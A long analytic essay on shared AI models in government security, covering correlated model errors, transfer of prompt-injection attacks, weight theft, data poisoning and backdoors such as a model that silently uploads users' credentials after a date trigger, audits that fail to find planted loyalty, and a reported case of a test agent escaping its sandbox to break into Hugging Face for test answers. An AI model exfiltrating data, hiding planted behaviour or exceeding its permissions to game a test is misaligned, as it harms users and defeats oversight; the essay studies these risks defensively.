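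Suppose one case in a thousand is of an unusual kind, and a dataset contains 1,000 cases chosen at random. The chance that the dataset has no example of the unusual kind is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. If five companies all train on this dataset, there is the same 37% chance that all five will lack an example. If each company collected its own 1,000 cases, that chance would be only 0.7%. Real training sets are much larger and overlap only partly, but the calculation shows why the number of companies can overstate the number of independent judgments.

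In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) similarly argues that when one model writes software and another checks it, buying the second from a different vendor changes the training procedure and perhaps the model's lineage, but usually leaves much of the training data in common. Ghanem proposes measuring the independence of each pair by dividing the share of the first model's flaws that the second misses by the share of flaws from other sources that it misses. If the second model misses 40% of the first model's flaws but only 10% of the others, the ratio is 4, meaning that four times as many of the first model's flaws get through as would if the two models were independent.

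When different AI models make the same mistakes in writing code, their programs can share vulnerabilities. Ghanem cites an analysis that found security flaws in at least 62% of about 331,000 programs written by nine models. The models made such errors at similar rates, and the errors were broadly the same. Two agencies could therefore use different models to write different programs and still end up with the same kind of flaw for an attacker to exploit.

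### The dispute over the baseline

Any claim that models fail together too often depends on a baseline for how often they would be expected to. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that this baseline is partly the analyst's choice. Their argument comes from within the field, since Nikhil Garg helped write the study by Kim and colleagues and Manish Raghavan co-wrote the 2021 paper on algorithmic monoculture.

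Their main objection is that a baseline based only on overall accuracy ignores differences in difficulty between questions. Suppose half the questions on a test are easy and half are hard, and two models each get 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones right, with independent errors on any given question. Each model is wrong 30% of the time, so the baseline predicts that both will be wrong on 9% of questions. Both will be wrong on 13%, only because some questions are harder than others.

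Jo and colleagues reanalysed the two leaderboards with a method from educational testing that estimates both the difficulty of each question and the ability of each model. On Helm, the correlations shrank greatly, and some became slightly negative. This suggests that question difficulty matters much more than Goel and colleagues had concluded. They had rejected difficulty as an explanation because similarity rose only slightly on harder questions.

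But the correction can also hide real similarity, because it estimates difficulty from the same models' answers. If every model has the same blind spot, the correction treats the questions in it as hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably have much in common, the correlations almost vanished. They reappeared as the researchers added other companies' models. The researchers also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

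Researchers could not tell whether the models on Helm form a monoculture, but they found one in the more varied Hugging Face data, where the models fell into two clusters. The clusters corresponded to who had built the models and how, and differences in subject knowledge did not explain them. The researchers advise choosing a varied set of models and questions, justifying the baseline in advance, and checking whether the result holds under other reasonable baselines.

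How often models fail on the same question matters more to an agency than why they do. In the example with easy and hard questions, both models are wrong on 13% of questions, whichever baseline an analyst uses. The cause matters when the agency decides how to respond. A differently built model may help if the models share a blind spot because of how their developers built them, but it probably won't help if the questions are hard for every model.

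An experiment with AI-written software suggests that variety can help even when programs' failures are far from independent. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a classic study by Knight and Leveson, in which 27 programs that people had written independently often failed on the same inputs. AI agents wrote 48 versions of the program, which failed an average of 387 times each on a million random tests. Groups of three versions, combined by majority vote, failed an average of 131 times.

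Voting removed about two thirds of the failures. Almost all the rest came from mistakes the versions shared, many of them where the specification was hard or ambiguous. If the versions had failed independently, a group of three would have failed less than once on average.

### Attacks that work on several models

An attacker looks for inputs that make a model fail, so an average over ordinary questions is weak evidence of the danger. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) gives more direct evidence from a public competition in which contestants tried to mislead AI agents by planting instructions in material the agents would read. The organisers then reran 2,679 successful attacks on 15 models.

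Attacks that broke Claude Opus 4.5, one of the most resistant models, succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. The exact rates are uncertain because they are based on only 44 attacks. Attacks that broke weak models worked mainly on other weak models.

Whether an attack transfers also depends on how similar the models are. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) compared 380 pairs of open-weight models and found that attacks never transferred poorly between very similar models, though they sometimes transferred well between dissimilar ones too. Some kinds of attack seldom transfer. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) proposes that attacks on a model's input can transfer to other models, but attacks on its internal representation of that input transfer only if the two models' representations are closely aligned. This would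 explain why researchers could transfer text attacks between language models but had little success with altered images.

Transfer rates do not show how many attacks an adversary would need to compromise most of a government's models. Suppose there are ten models and two attacks, each of which works on five models. If both attacks work on the same five, they compromise only those five, but if each works on a different five, they compromise all ten. The average success rate is 50% in both cases.

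*Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) introduces a measure of how far models share weaknesses. Systemic adversarial robustness is the smallest number of distinct attacks needed to compromise a chosen share of a group of models, divided by the number of models in the group. For a group of ten models with the share set at 100%, the result is 0.1 if one attack compromises them all and 1 if each model needs its own attack.

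They used the measure to study distillation, in which developers train one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. They trained two groups of open-weight models first on outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and then on outputs of Claude Opus. The table gives the average number of attacks needed to compromise every model in the group.

| Group | Before distillation | After DeepSeek-R1 | After Claude Opus as well |
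|---|---|---|---|
| Six models | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
| Eight models from five developers | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |

Part of this decline could be due to each model becoming easier to attack. The researchers compared the two effects in a third group of ten small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The average robustness of the individual models fell by 5.3%, while the systemic measure, for compromising 85% of the group, fell by 15.0%. Testing each model separately would have missed much of the change.

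The models were small and medium-sized, and the researchers had full access to them. An outsider would have such access to a closed frontier model only if someone stole its weights. The figures are estimates, and the true numbers may be lower because the search could have missed more efficient attacks. The experiment shows that a common teacher can give models common weaknesses, but it does not show how far this has happened among the models that agencies buy.

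### What a second model adds

Suppose that a government uses two models, each with a 5% chance of compromise in a year. If they fail independently, the chance that both fall is 0.25%, as with the two products in the ten-agency example. If a successful attack on one has a 50% chance of working on the other, it is 0.05 × 0.5, or 2.5%, ten times as high. (This leaves out the small chance that attackers break the second model in a separate way.)

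| Success of an attack on the other model | Both models fall | At least one falls |
|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| 44% | 2.2% | 7.8% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 7.5% |
| 81% | about 4.1% | about 5.9% |
| 100%, as with one shared model | 5% | 5% |

If half the attacks that break one model also break the second, adding the second model only halves the chance of a total loss. The 44% and 81% figures are the competition's lowest and highest transfer rates for attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5. They are only a rough guide to a government's risk, because an attacker would also have to get the attack to both models and past any filters.

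The example treats the two models as equally strong. A strong model might instead have a 1% chance of being compromised each year, and a weak one a 10% chance. If 80% of successful attacks on the strong model also work on the weak one, both would be compromised in 0.8% of years. Only 8% of successful attacks on the weak model would then work on the strong one, which fits the competition's finding that attacks on weak models mostly fail on strong ones.

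If a government relied on the weak model, keeping the strong one in reserve would cut its chance of a total loss from 10% to 0.8%. A government that already had the strong model would gain little from adding the weak one, because its chance of a total loss would fall only from 1% to 0.8%, while its chance of losing at least one model would rise to 10.2%.

### Which defences of monoculture apply to security

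Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that critics have exaggerated the danger of using one algorithm everywhere. They write mostly about hiring and mention computer security only in a footnote, so each of their arguments needs checking before it is applied to attacks.

Hedden and Raghavan's longest argument is only about fairness. They argue that if every employer used the same hiring algorithm, it may change who is unemployed but not how many people are, because the number of jobs is roughly the same either way. Critics fear that the people the algorithm ranks badly would be shut out of every job. The simulation by Kim and colleagues seems to support this fear. When 20 firms each chose a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been unrelated.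 Hedden and Raghavan reply that what matters is who gets a job, rather than an interview.

Attacks are not limited by any such fixed number, so an attacker who compromises one agency can still compromise another. Hedden and Raghavan recognise that their defence fails where several institutions can all make the same choice, as when every film festival gives its acting prize to the same person. It would also fail for a public benefit owed to everyone who qualifies, because a shared model could wrongly reject more people without leaving more places for others.

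Hedden and Raghavan's discussion of gaming has a closer parallel in security. A single algorithm gives applicants one target to study, as a shared model does for attackers. Hedden and Raghavan answer that using different algorithms does not remove the incentive to game them, since an applicant can pick one firm and learn to beat its algorithm. An attacker who needs access to only one agency can likewise pick the one with the weakest model. They suggest averaging the scores of several algorithms, so that beating one of them gains an applicant less. Averaging would also hinder an attacker, but less if the same attack works on most of the models.

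They also reply to the argument that independent judgments are collectively more accurate. Algorithms trained on overlapping data make correlated errors, so using several of them adds less information than critics assume. These correlated errors are also a reason to expect less from diversity in security, although they hardly count in favour of a shared model. The objection they find most compelling is that people who all follow one algorithm may never discover a better option. That problem concerns learning over time and has little to do with attacks or fairness.

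Finally, they argue that discrimination is easier to find and correct when every decision comes from one algorithm. The same is true of a security flaw in shared software. When one company discovered the back door in Orion, all the other customers were warned.

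## How theft of or tampering with a shared model compares with the two precedents

An attacker can exploit a shared model by finding a weakness it already has or by planting a new one. Stealing the weights lets the attacker search for weaknesses in private. This resembles the 2004 leak of Windows source code, which Geer brought up in his debate with Charney. Tampering with the model before delivery resembles the Orion update, and it removes the need to search for an existing weakness.

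### What the leaked Windows code gave away

On 12 February 2004 Microsoft learned that parts of the source code for Windows 2000 and Windows NT 4.0 were on the internet. Three days later an alert on Bugtraq (2004), a security mailing list, described a flaw in Internet Explorer 5. The flaw let a specially made picture file run an attacker's program on any computer whose browser loaded it. The finder said he found it while reading the leaked code.

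Microsoft (2004) answered that it had already found the flaw and fixed it in the latest release of the browser. In the debate that June, Geer conceded that people might only have rediscovered flaws, but argued that a flaw stays dangerous until the vendor has both disclosed and repaired it. In its statement, Microsoft told customers on five versions of Windows to upgrade their browsers, which partly supports Geer's argument because anyone who had not upgraded was exposed. Still, one flaw in an old browser, already known to Microsoft, is weak evidence that the leak revealed many secret flaws.

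### What a thief could do with the weights

Stealing a frontier model's weights would probably take a capable attacker. The commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts security at the companies that make these models at about level 3 on a scale from the research organisation RAND. That level is meant to disrupt criminal gangs and dishonest employees, but not attackers with greater resources.

In September 2026, US agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from Claude, GPT and Gemini, according to IBTimes UK's *US Names Six Chinese AI Firms Accused of Stealing Claude, GPT* (2026). This differs from weight theft because extracting capabilities usually means distillation, which produces an imitation of the model rather than a copy. Attackers might still find an imitation useful for practice, since distillation can pass on weaknesses too, but it would be a less reliable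 guide than the original.

Stealing a closed model's weights would help an attacker more than the 2004 leak of Windows source code did. Anyone could already buy Windows and test attacks on it at home, so the leak only added the ability to read some of the code. Outsiders can use a closed model only through the vendor's service, where the vendor can record their requests and close suspicious accounts, but a thief with the weights could run the model unobserved.

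Suppose an attacker needs 10,000 attempts to find an input that works, and defenders notice one failed attempt in a thousand. The chance of making all those attempts against a live system without anyone noticing is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. An attacker who has stolen a copy of the model can make the failed attempts on that copy and send the agency only the input that worked.

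The weights also make the search more efficient, because an attacker who has them can calculate which small changes to an input will push the model towards a wrong answer. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues used this method in tests on programs that recognise handwritten digits. But the thief still has to find the model's flaws by experiment, because nobody can spot them by reading the weights the way the reader of the Windows code spotted a mistake in a passage.

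*Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, points out that a thief could also remove the model's safety training. The thief would then have a powerful tool that no longer refuses harmful requests. The agencies' copies would keep their safety training, however, and an attack that works on the altered copy might fail on theirs.

After finding a promising input, the thief still needs to get it to an agency's model, perhaps by hiding it in an email, a public comment or a web page that the model reads. The competition described in the previous section showed that such planted instructions can mislead AI agents. The model must also have authority worth misusing. The picture file of 2004 could run a program on the victim's computer, but a model that only writes summaries can only be tricked into writing a bad one.

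If the attack succeeds at one agency, the thief can try it at every other agency that uses the same weights. Researchers have tested the search and the planted instructions separately, but the full sequence, from stolen weights to an attack on several agencies, is conjecture.

Stolen weights would become less useful to an attacker as agencies moved to newer models. The flaw found in Internet Explorer 5 reportedly did not affect version 6, and an attack developed on a stolen model might likewise fail on its successor, though many attacks work on more than one model. An agency that kept the same version for a long time would remain exposed for longer. If an agency uses an open-weight model, attackers can download the weights without having to steal them, but the agency's own security staff can study the model just as closely.

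### How tampering with a model compares with Orion

The Orion attackers swapped one source file while SolarWinds was building the program. An attacker can tamper with a model in more places: the text it learns from, the training process, the finished weights, and the code that loads and runs them. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats tampering with the code separately, because malicious code in a model file is ordinary malware that existing scanners can look for. A model with altered weights has learned to behave normally except under a condition the attacker chose, called the trigger, and its weights contain no malicious code for scanners to find.

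| Step | Orion | A shared model | Status of the model case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | Attackers swapped a source file during the build | Attackers alter the training data, the weights or an update | Shown in tests, with up to 32 billion weights |
| Checks before release | SolarWinds signed the program as usual | Standard tests reveal nothing suspicious | Shown in tests, with up to 8 billion weights |
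| Delivery | Customers installed the update | Agencies adopt the new version | Conjecture |
| Waiting | The back door did nothing for 12 to 14 days | The model behaves normally until the trigger appears | Shown in tests |
| Choice of targets | Attackers chose after seeing who had installed it | The trigger matches a particular place or network | Shown in tests |
| Action | Attackers gave commands and used Orion's privileges | The model misuses the permissions it has | Shown in tests, but not on agencies |

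An attacker has to alter only a small amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase when the training data included 250 altered documents, but 100 were not enough. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text. Adding more clean text did not dilute the effect, contrary to what researchers had expected.

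Gibberish is a loss of service that people would notice quickly. But Souly and colleagues also trained models to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present, which is closer to a back door that accepts commands. A separate experiment used a trigger that made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) studied how similar language-switching triggers work in models with up to 24 billion weights. All these models are well behind the frontier, so the results show that the method works but not how many documents it would take to affect a model that agencies buy.

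For an agency, planted actions are more worrying than planted text. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) retrained two small open-weight models to act as software assistants. Once the system date reached 2026, the models carried out the user's request but also sent the user's credentials to an outside address. They did both in at least 99.6% of 1,000 triggered requests, and none of their replies mentioned the upload. When the original models were shown the same upload, they mentioned it in over 90% of replies.

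On 18 standard tests, the larger of the two models did about as well as the original. The smaller one scored about six points lower on average, though harmless retraining might also cause such a drop. A customer relying on test scores would have had little reason to suspect either model, and testing before 2026 would not have triggered the planted behaviour.

A date trigger activates the planted behaviour everywhere at once, which a spy might not want. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes planted behaviour that depends on the user's location, network address or language, and an attacker could presumably use such a condition to target one agency. But the attacker would have to choose the agency before training the model, whereas the Orion attackers could wait to see who had installed the update before choosing targets.

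The SolarWinds attackers could also change their plans after getting in, and that flexibility is harder to build into a model. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models with up to 32 billion weights to favour a particular politician in varied conversations with users who held certain views. Even with about 60,000 training conversations, the models did this in only about 70% of the cases where they should have. By comparison, a fixed response to a fixed phrase appeared 100% of the time after fewer than 900 examples.

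### How well tests find planted behaviour

Lamerton and Roger then tried to expose the planted loyalty by questioning the models in five ways. The auditors never succeeded without knowing which politician benefited, even if they knew what triggered the behaviour. When they did know the politician, they succeeded in at most 17% of 30 attempts with any one method and model. An agency would rarely know this about a model it had just bought.

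Checking the training data worked better. When an eighth of the data was poisoned, another AI model gave its highest concern rating to 7 of 100 sampled conversations, 5 of which were poisoned. When about 3% was poisoned, it gave that rating to 3, 1 of which was poisoned. These are small numbers, and an attacker might need far less poison. At the proportion of poison in Souly's largest models, about one in 6,000 random samples of 100 equally long passages would include a poisoned one. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) also found that a planted preference could survive 11 defences applied to the training data, although audits of the finished model sometimes detected it.

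Microsoft built a scanner that uses a model's weights to detect planted behaviour. When training examples plant a behaviour in a model, the model tends to memorise them unusually well, so the scanner gets it to repeat pieces of its training text. The scanner then looks for phrases that make the model's output unusually predictable. Such a scanner found 36 of 41 models poisoned to give a fixed response and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

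Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare, since a scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the thirteen. The scanner is also less reliable when the planted behaviour varies. It needs the model's weights, so an agency that uses a closed model through the vendor's service would have to rely on the vendor to run the scanner.

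Tests like these can point investigators toward a trigger without identifying it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method for recovering triggers and reports a trial on a model whose trigger contained the word "deployment". The method ranked phrases about deployment first, though none of them set off the planted behaviour. Investigators with access to a model's internal activity can sometimes detect planted behaviour as it starts. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites detectors that, in controlled tests, ranked planted behaviour above normal behaviour more than 99% of the time.

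A monitor can also check the model's actions instead of its words. Pallakonda and colleagues built one that inspects each command before it runs. In a test on 10,007 commands, it caught every malicious upload and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate commands. All the malicious commands were the same upload, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how it would handle others. At the 1.73% rate, an agency whose agents issued 10,000 legitimate commands a day would get about 173 false alarms.

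### Why a valid signature is not enough

The tampered Orion update had a genuine signature, and a vendor can sign a model in the same way. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes that vendors also sign statements about how they trained the model, including the data and code, and tie each statement to the exact file they deliver. This would prevent someone from swapping the file on the way to an agency. But if the vendor doesn't know that an attacker has added poisoned documents to the training data, it can sign an honest statement about a model that contains planted behaviour.

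Software can also be checked by rebuilding it from its source code. The Orion attackers did not change the stored source code, so a second build on a clean computer would not have contained the back door. Comparing that build with the program SolarWinds shipped could have exposed the tampering, provided the build process normally produces identical results from the same code.

Retraining a model does not normally give identical weights, partly because computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts with 1.00, each small number is lost in the rounding and the total is 1.00. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. Training involves a huge number of such sums, and different machines add them in different orders. Two training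 runs can therefore end with slightly different weights even if nobody has tampered with either, so a difference in weights is not evidence of tampering.

In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) avoided this by fixing the order of the sums and the other sources of variation, which made the computation somewhat slower. They work for Gensyn, which developed the software for this. Their model has 1.6 billion weights, and anyone can repeat a single step of its training on an ordinary computer and check that the result is identical. Repeating the whole run on one machine is not feasible, so they want many people to check different steps.

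This is difficult to apply to frontier models. According to *OVIG* (2026), exact repetition is hard to achieve in systems tuned for speed, and mathematical proofs that a model was trained as claimed still require a lot of computation for large models. Vendors also want to keep their methods secret. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes a way for outsiders to check what data went into a model without learning how the vendor trained it.

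Even a perfect repetition would miss poisoned data. If the training data are corrupt, repeating the training correctly plants the same behaviour again.

### Where the comparisons weaken

A stolen or tampered model does not spread by itself from agency to agency, so the cascade failures described in the 2003 report are not the obvious danger. That might change if AI agents write to each other. If each misled agent passed the attacker's text to ten others, the attack would keep growing as long as it worked on more than one in ten of them. This scenario is conjecture, but its threshold resembles the one that the George Mason team looked for in computer networks.

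Agencies also give the same model different instructions, filters and permissions. A thief can test an attack on the stolen weights but cannot easily reproduce the rest of an agency's system. This variety would stop protecting agencies if they all bought the same agent software. Ghanem warns that when several systems share instructions and tools, they are also vulnerable to the same planted instructions and faulty settings.

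A model can give different outputs for the same input, so an attack may work on one attempt and fail on the next. This makes attacks less reliable but also makes incidents harder to investigate, because staff who repeat the suspicious request may see nothing wrong.

The vendor's control over a hosted model is perhaps the largest difference from both precedents. In 2004 Microsoft had to persuade customers to upgrade their browsers, and in 2020 each agency had to disconnect its own Orion servers. The vendor of a hosted model can replace a faulty version for every customer at once, but it can also deliver a tampered version just as widely. Some Orion customers avoided the compromise because they put off the update, and users of a hosted model may not have that option. An agency that runs its own fixed copy can still delay updates, but it has to replace a bad version itself.

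### Whether agents have Orion's privileges

A model that only answers questions has far less access to the rest of the network than Orion had. An agent that can open email, change code and read shared files has some of that access, but usually no more than the employee or team it works for.

Such an agent is in one respect easier to attack than Orion was. The Orion attackers had to tamper with an update to get in, whereas anyone can write to an agent that reads outside email. Some networks escaped the Orion attack because a firewall blocked the server's outgoing connections, but an agent that sends email for its user has a permitted way to send information out.

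Federal agencies were still experimenting with AI agents in August 2026, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (2026). The General Services Administration was preparing an event where government employees would connect AI systems to agency data and public services in test environments without restricted data.

The same article describes an agent gaining access that nobody had given it. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, with some safeguards deliberately reduced. An agent used a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and spent days moving through its systems looking for answers to the test. Nobody had stolen or tampered with the model, and OpenAI had not told it to attack Hugging Face.

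This real intrusion shows that a capable agent can reach beyond the permissions an agency grants it. One security executive told Nextgov/FCW that the odds of a comparable federal incident were "seven out of 10". She works for a company that sells security products, and the article gives no period for the estimate, so it is little more than an expression of concern.

### One attack on three agencies

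Suppose three agencies use the same version of a model. A pension agency uses it to summarise letters from the public. At a research agency, it reads employees' email and shared files and can send email on their behalf. At a software agency, it reads bug reports from the public and can change the code of a program that forty other agencies install. This example and its figures are hypothetical.

In the theft case, the attacker finds text that misleads the stolen copy in 80% of attempts. The agencies' own instructions and filters cut this to 40%, and the attacker sends each agency three messages. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one message works is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%, at any one agency, and the chance that this happens at all three is about 48%. The attempts would probably not be fully independent, because text that fails on one copy of the weights is more likely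 to fail on another. That makes it more likely that the attack succeeds at all three agencies or fails at all three.

| Agency | What happens if the model is misled | What else the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Pension | An official receives a false summary | The official does not read the letter |
| Research | The model emails out files that one employee can open | The agency allows email to the attacker's address |
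| Software | The model adds a flaw to the shared program | Nobody notices the change during review |

The same attack leads the pension agency to make one bad decision and the research agency to lose secrets, but at the software agency it may start a supply-chain compromise that affects forty other agencies.

Instead of stealing the weights, an attacker could tamper with the model so that it sends files to an outside address after a certain date, without needing a message to trigger it. The pension agency would be unaffected, because its model cannot send anything. The research agency would fare worse than in the theft case, since the model may send out the files of every employee who uses it, not only those who received a message. If the software agency's model can connect to the internet, the attacker would get the agency's source code but would not get a flaw into the shared program, because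 the model was altered only to copy files.

Once someone discovers either attack, the vendor can replace the model at any agency that uses its hosted service. In the theft case, replacing the model would not remove a flaw already written into the shared program, and the forty agencies would keep installing the program until somebody found the flaw.

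## Which remedies carry over to shared models

A standby model at the software agency would have kept its programmers working, but the flaw would have stayed in the shared program. A rule that a person must approve every change might have kept the flaw out. The remedies proposed since 2003 protect against different losses, so an agency has to decide whether secrecy, correct operation or service matters most to it.

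### A cap on any one model's share

Officials would have trouble measuring compliance with a 50% cap on any one model, like the cap Geer and colleagues proposed for operating systems. They could count users, tokens or tasks, with very different results. Suppose one model handles 45% of a department's requests, including every check on outgoing payments. The department meets the cap, but a single fault in the model can still let false invoices through across the department. Officials would also have to count Claude bought from Amazon and Claude bought from Google as one model if the weights are the same.

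Applying the cap to each function separately would deal with the payments problem. Picker's reasoning about substitutes implies that agencies that can do each other's work should use different models. Some could then keep working if one model failed, and officials could compare results. Using different models would do much less to protect secrets, and a second model would give a thief another way to reach any secret that several agencies hold.

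No federal rule caps a model's share of government use. GSA's low prices for several products encourage variety more cheaply than a cap would, but every agency could still choose the same product. Without the survey of existing monocultures that Schwartz and colleagues recommended, nobody could tell whether agencies were complying with a cap.

### A second model kept ready

The 2026 order to stop using Claude was an unplanned test of this remedy. Most civilian agencies stopped within a week, while the Pentagon took just over seven months.

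An agency that contracts for a second model still has to adapt its instructions to that model, get the model authorised for the agency's data and test it again whenever either model changes. These preparations are probably the main cost, since agencies pay OpenAI and Anthropic only for what they use. An agency could also send a small part of its routine work to the second model to find problems before an emergency.

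The standby model should share as little as possible with the main one. Chen and colleagues found that where diversity improved security, varying several layers of software worked better than varying one. Two different models can still fail together if they are on the same cloud and run by the same agent software.

If most agencies choose the same standby vendor, a sudden switch could also overload it. Picker gave the blackout of August 2003 as an example of how failures spread through connected systems. When one overloaded power line in Ohio shut down, lines in adjacent areas had to carry more power than they could handle, and the blackout spread to nearly 50 million people. The risk of overload is probably greatest on clouds reserved for government, which have fewer spare machines.

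A standby model helps most with loss of service. It is less reliable after an attack, because the same attack may work on both models. If half of the attacks that work on the main model also work on the standby, switching fails half the time. Switching also can't recover stolen data.

Adding a second model may even make theft more likely. Suppose each model has a 5% chance of compromise in a year and half of successful attacks transfer to the other. If both models can open the same files, the chance that attackers compromise at least one is 7.5%. If the second model is a standby with no access to the files until the agency needs it, the chance stays at 5%. An agency that wants to compare the two models' answers has to give both some data, but it can limit the second to the documents being checked and give it no tools.

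### Isolation and least privilege

In 2020, firewalls that blocked Orion's outgoing connections protected networks running the tampered software. Least privilege applies the same idea inside a network by giving each program only the access its task requires. In simulations, Chen and colleagues found that one of the two most effective defences was to block every connection and function call not explicitly authorised. The other was to reduce the number of flaws or keep attackers from obtaining exploits.

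In the example of the three agencies, the research agency's model can read outside email, open internal files and send messages. An attacker who has stolen the weights needs all three abilities to get files out by email, so the agency can stop this attack by removing whichever ability the agency needs least. Blocking outside email would not stop behaviour planted in the weights. To stop that, the agency would have to restrict the model's access to files or its outgoing connections.

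These limits protect secrecy best. They also limit how far a misled model can alter records, but the pension agency's model could still give an official a false summary. Schneider also recommended technology for tracing how one request led to another. For an AI agent, such tracing would help investigators identify which email caused which action.

Isolation protects an agency's service if the agency runs its own copy of the model, as the Pentagon did with Claude. Picker thought isolation was cheap because another copy of Windows costs almost nothing. Copying weights is cheap too, but running a frontier model takes costly hardware, and each copy gives thieves another place to steal the weights. If ten agencies each hold a copy, and each copy has an independent 1% chance of being stolen in a year, the chance of at least one theft that year is about 9.6%.

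AI companies already use some isolation. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). The company also has a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. An agent that issues two commands a second could still issue 70 in that time, and nobody can give the order until someone notices a problem.

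OpenAI built the halt for its own jobs, so it would not stop a copy of a model that an agency runs on its own machines. Extending the halt to government customers would limit the damage from a hijacked agent but also create a switch that could cut off every agency at once. The Pentagon objected to Anthropic partly because it feared a vendor might have such a switch. An agency that wants this protection would do better to control the switch for its own agents.

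### Standard configurations

The White House imposed standard Windows settings in 2007 because experts could prepare one configuration better than each office could prepare its own. Agencies can also misconfigure AI agents, such as by letting one change payroll records when it only needs to read them. On shared platforms such as GSA's USAi and the Pentagon's GenAI.mil, one team could set safe permissions for everyone.

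Common rules for record-keeping would also help. Uneven records hampered the Orion investigation. Records matter even more with a model because investigators may not be able to reproduce a suspicious answer.

The disadvantage of standard settings is that one bad setting exposes every agency. If someone who has stolen the model also knows the standard instructions and filters, they can practise attacks on the same setup the agencies use. Agencies could avoid some of this risk by standardising permissions and records but writing their own instructions. If the standard settings were only a minimum, skilled administrators could also choose stricter ones, as CERIAS wanted for Windows.

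Standard settings do little about a flaw in a model's weights. They reduce careless leaks and accidental changes to data, but they prevent only those outages that a bad setting would have caused.

### Artificial diversity

Memory randomisation stops many attacks because they depend on exact addresses. But an attacker trying to mislead a model can instead use ordinary language, which every agency's copy has to understand.

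Schneider noted a similar gap in 2008. The random changes his workshop studied did not protect programs in interpreted languages, where another program reads and carries out the instructions as it goes. An attack written in such a language does not depend on where the code sits in memory.

Agencies could try to create variety by fine-tuning a shared model, which means training it further on their own examples. But their versions would all start from the same weights and would probably remain similar enough for attacks to transfer between them. A model can also memorise pieces of its training text, so fine-tuning on confidential files also risks leaking them.

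Retraining may not correct shared mistakes either, because it cannot make up for examples missing from the data, as Cohen and colleagues showed. If one case in a thousand is unusual, a developer needs about 4,600 random cases for a 99% chance of including at least one unusual case, however many models it trains.

Separate filters are easier to vary between agencies than the shared model itself. An attack that gets past one agency's filter may fail at another, which protects the second agency's secrets and keeps its system working correctly. But a filter also blocks some legitimate work, which may be why Claude refused prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

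Testing each variation also costs money. Ten fine-tuned versions need ten sets of tests after each update, and a fault reported by one agency may not appear at another. Claude Gov already differs from the commercial Claude, but Anthropic made it to suit national security users rather than to keep attacks from transferring.

### Component lists and signed builds

A component list for an AI product would name the model version, the filters, the agent software and the cloud service. It would also name any model whose outputs the developer used for training, since distillation can pass on that model's weaknesses.

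Such a list would have been useful in February 2026, when the health department had to ask its employees what depended on Claude. It would also show an agency whether its main product and its backup run on the same weights. It would mostly help keep services running, because agencies could find and replace a withdrawn or faulty model faster. If someone stole a model's weights, officials could also use the list to see which systems to protect first.

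Signatures protect against a swapped model file, but neither they nor a list of the models and data a vendor trained on catches poisoned training data. Both measures cost little compared with running a second model, though vendors may resist providing the list.

### Inspectors inside the companies

FedRAMP approved a Microsoft cloud product that FedRAMP's own reviewers could not vouch for. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the two companies, where they can see much more than a customer can.

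Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, would have access similar to an employee's. The team has six members and uses equipment that Anthropic supplies, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto the team's conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require some redactions.

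METR has already published a conclusion less favourable than Anthropic's own. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR could also disclose whether its findings depended on redacted information.

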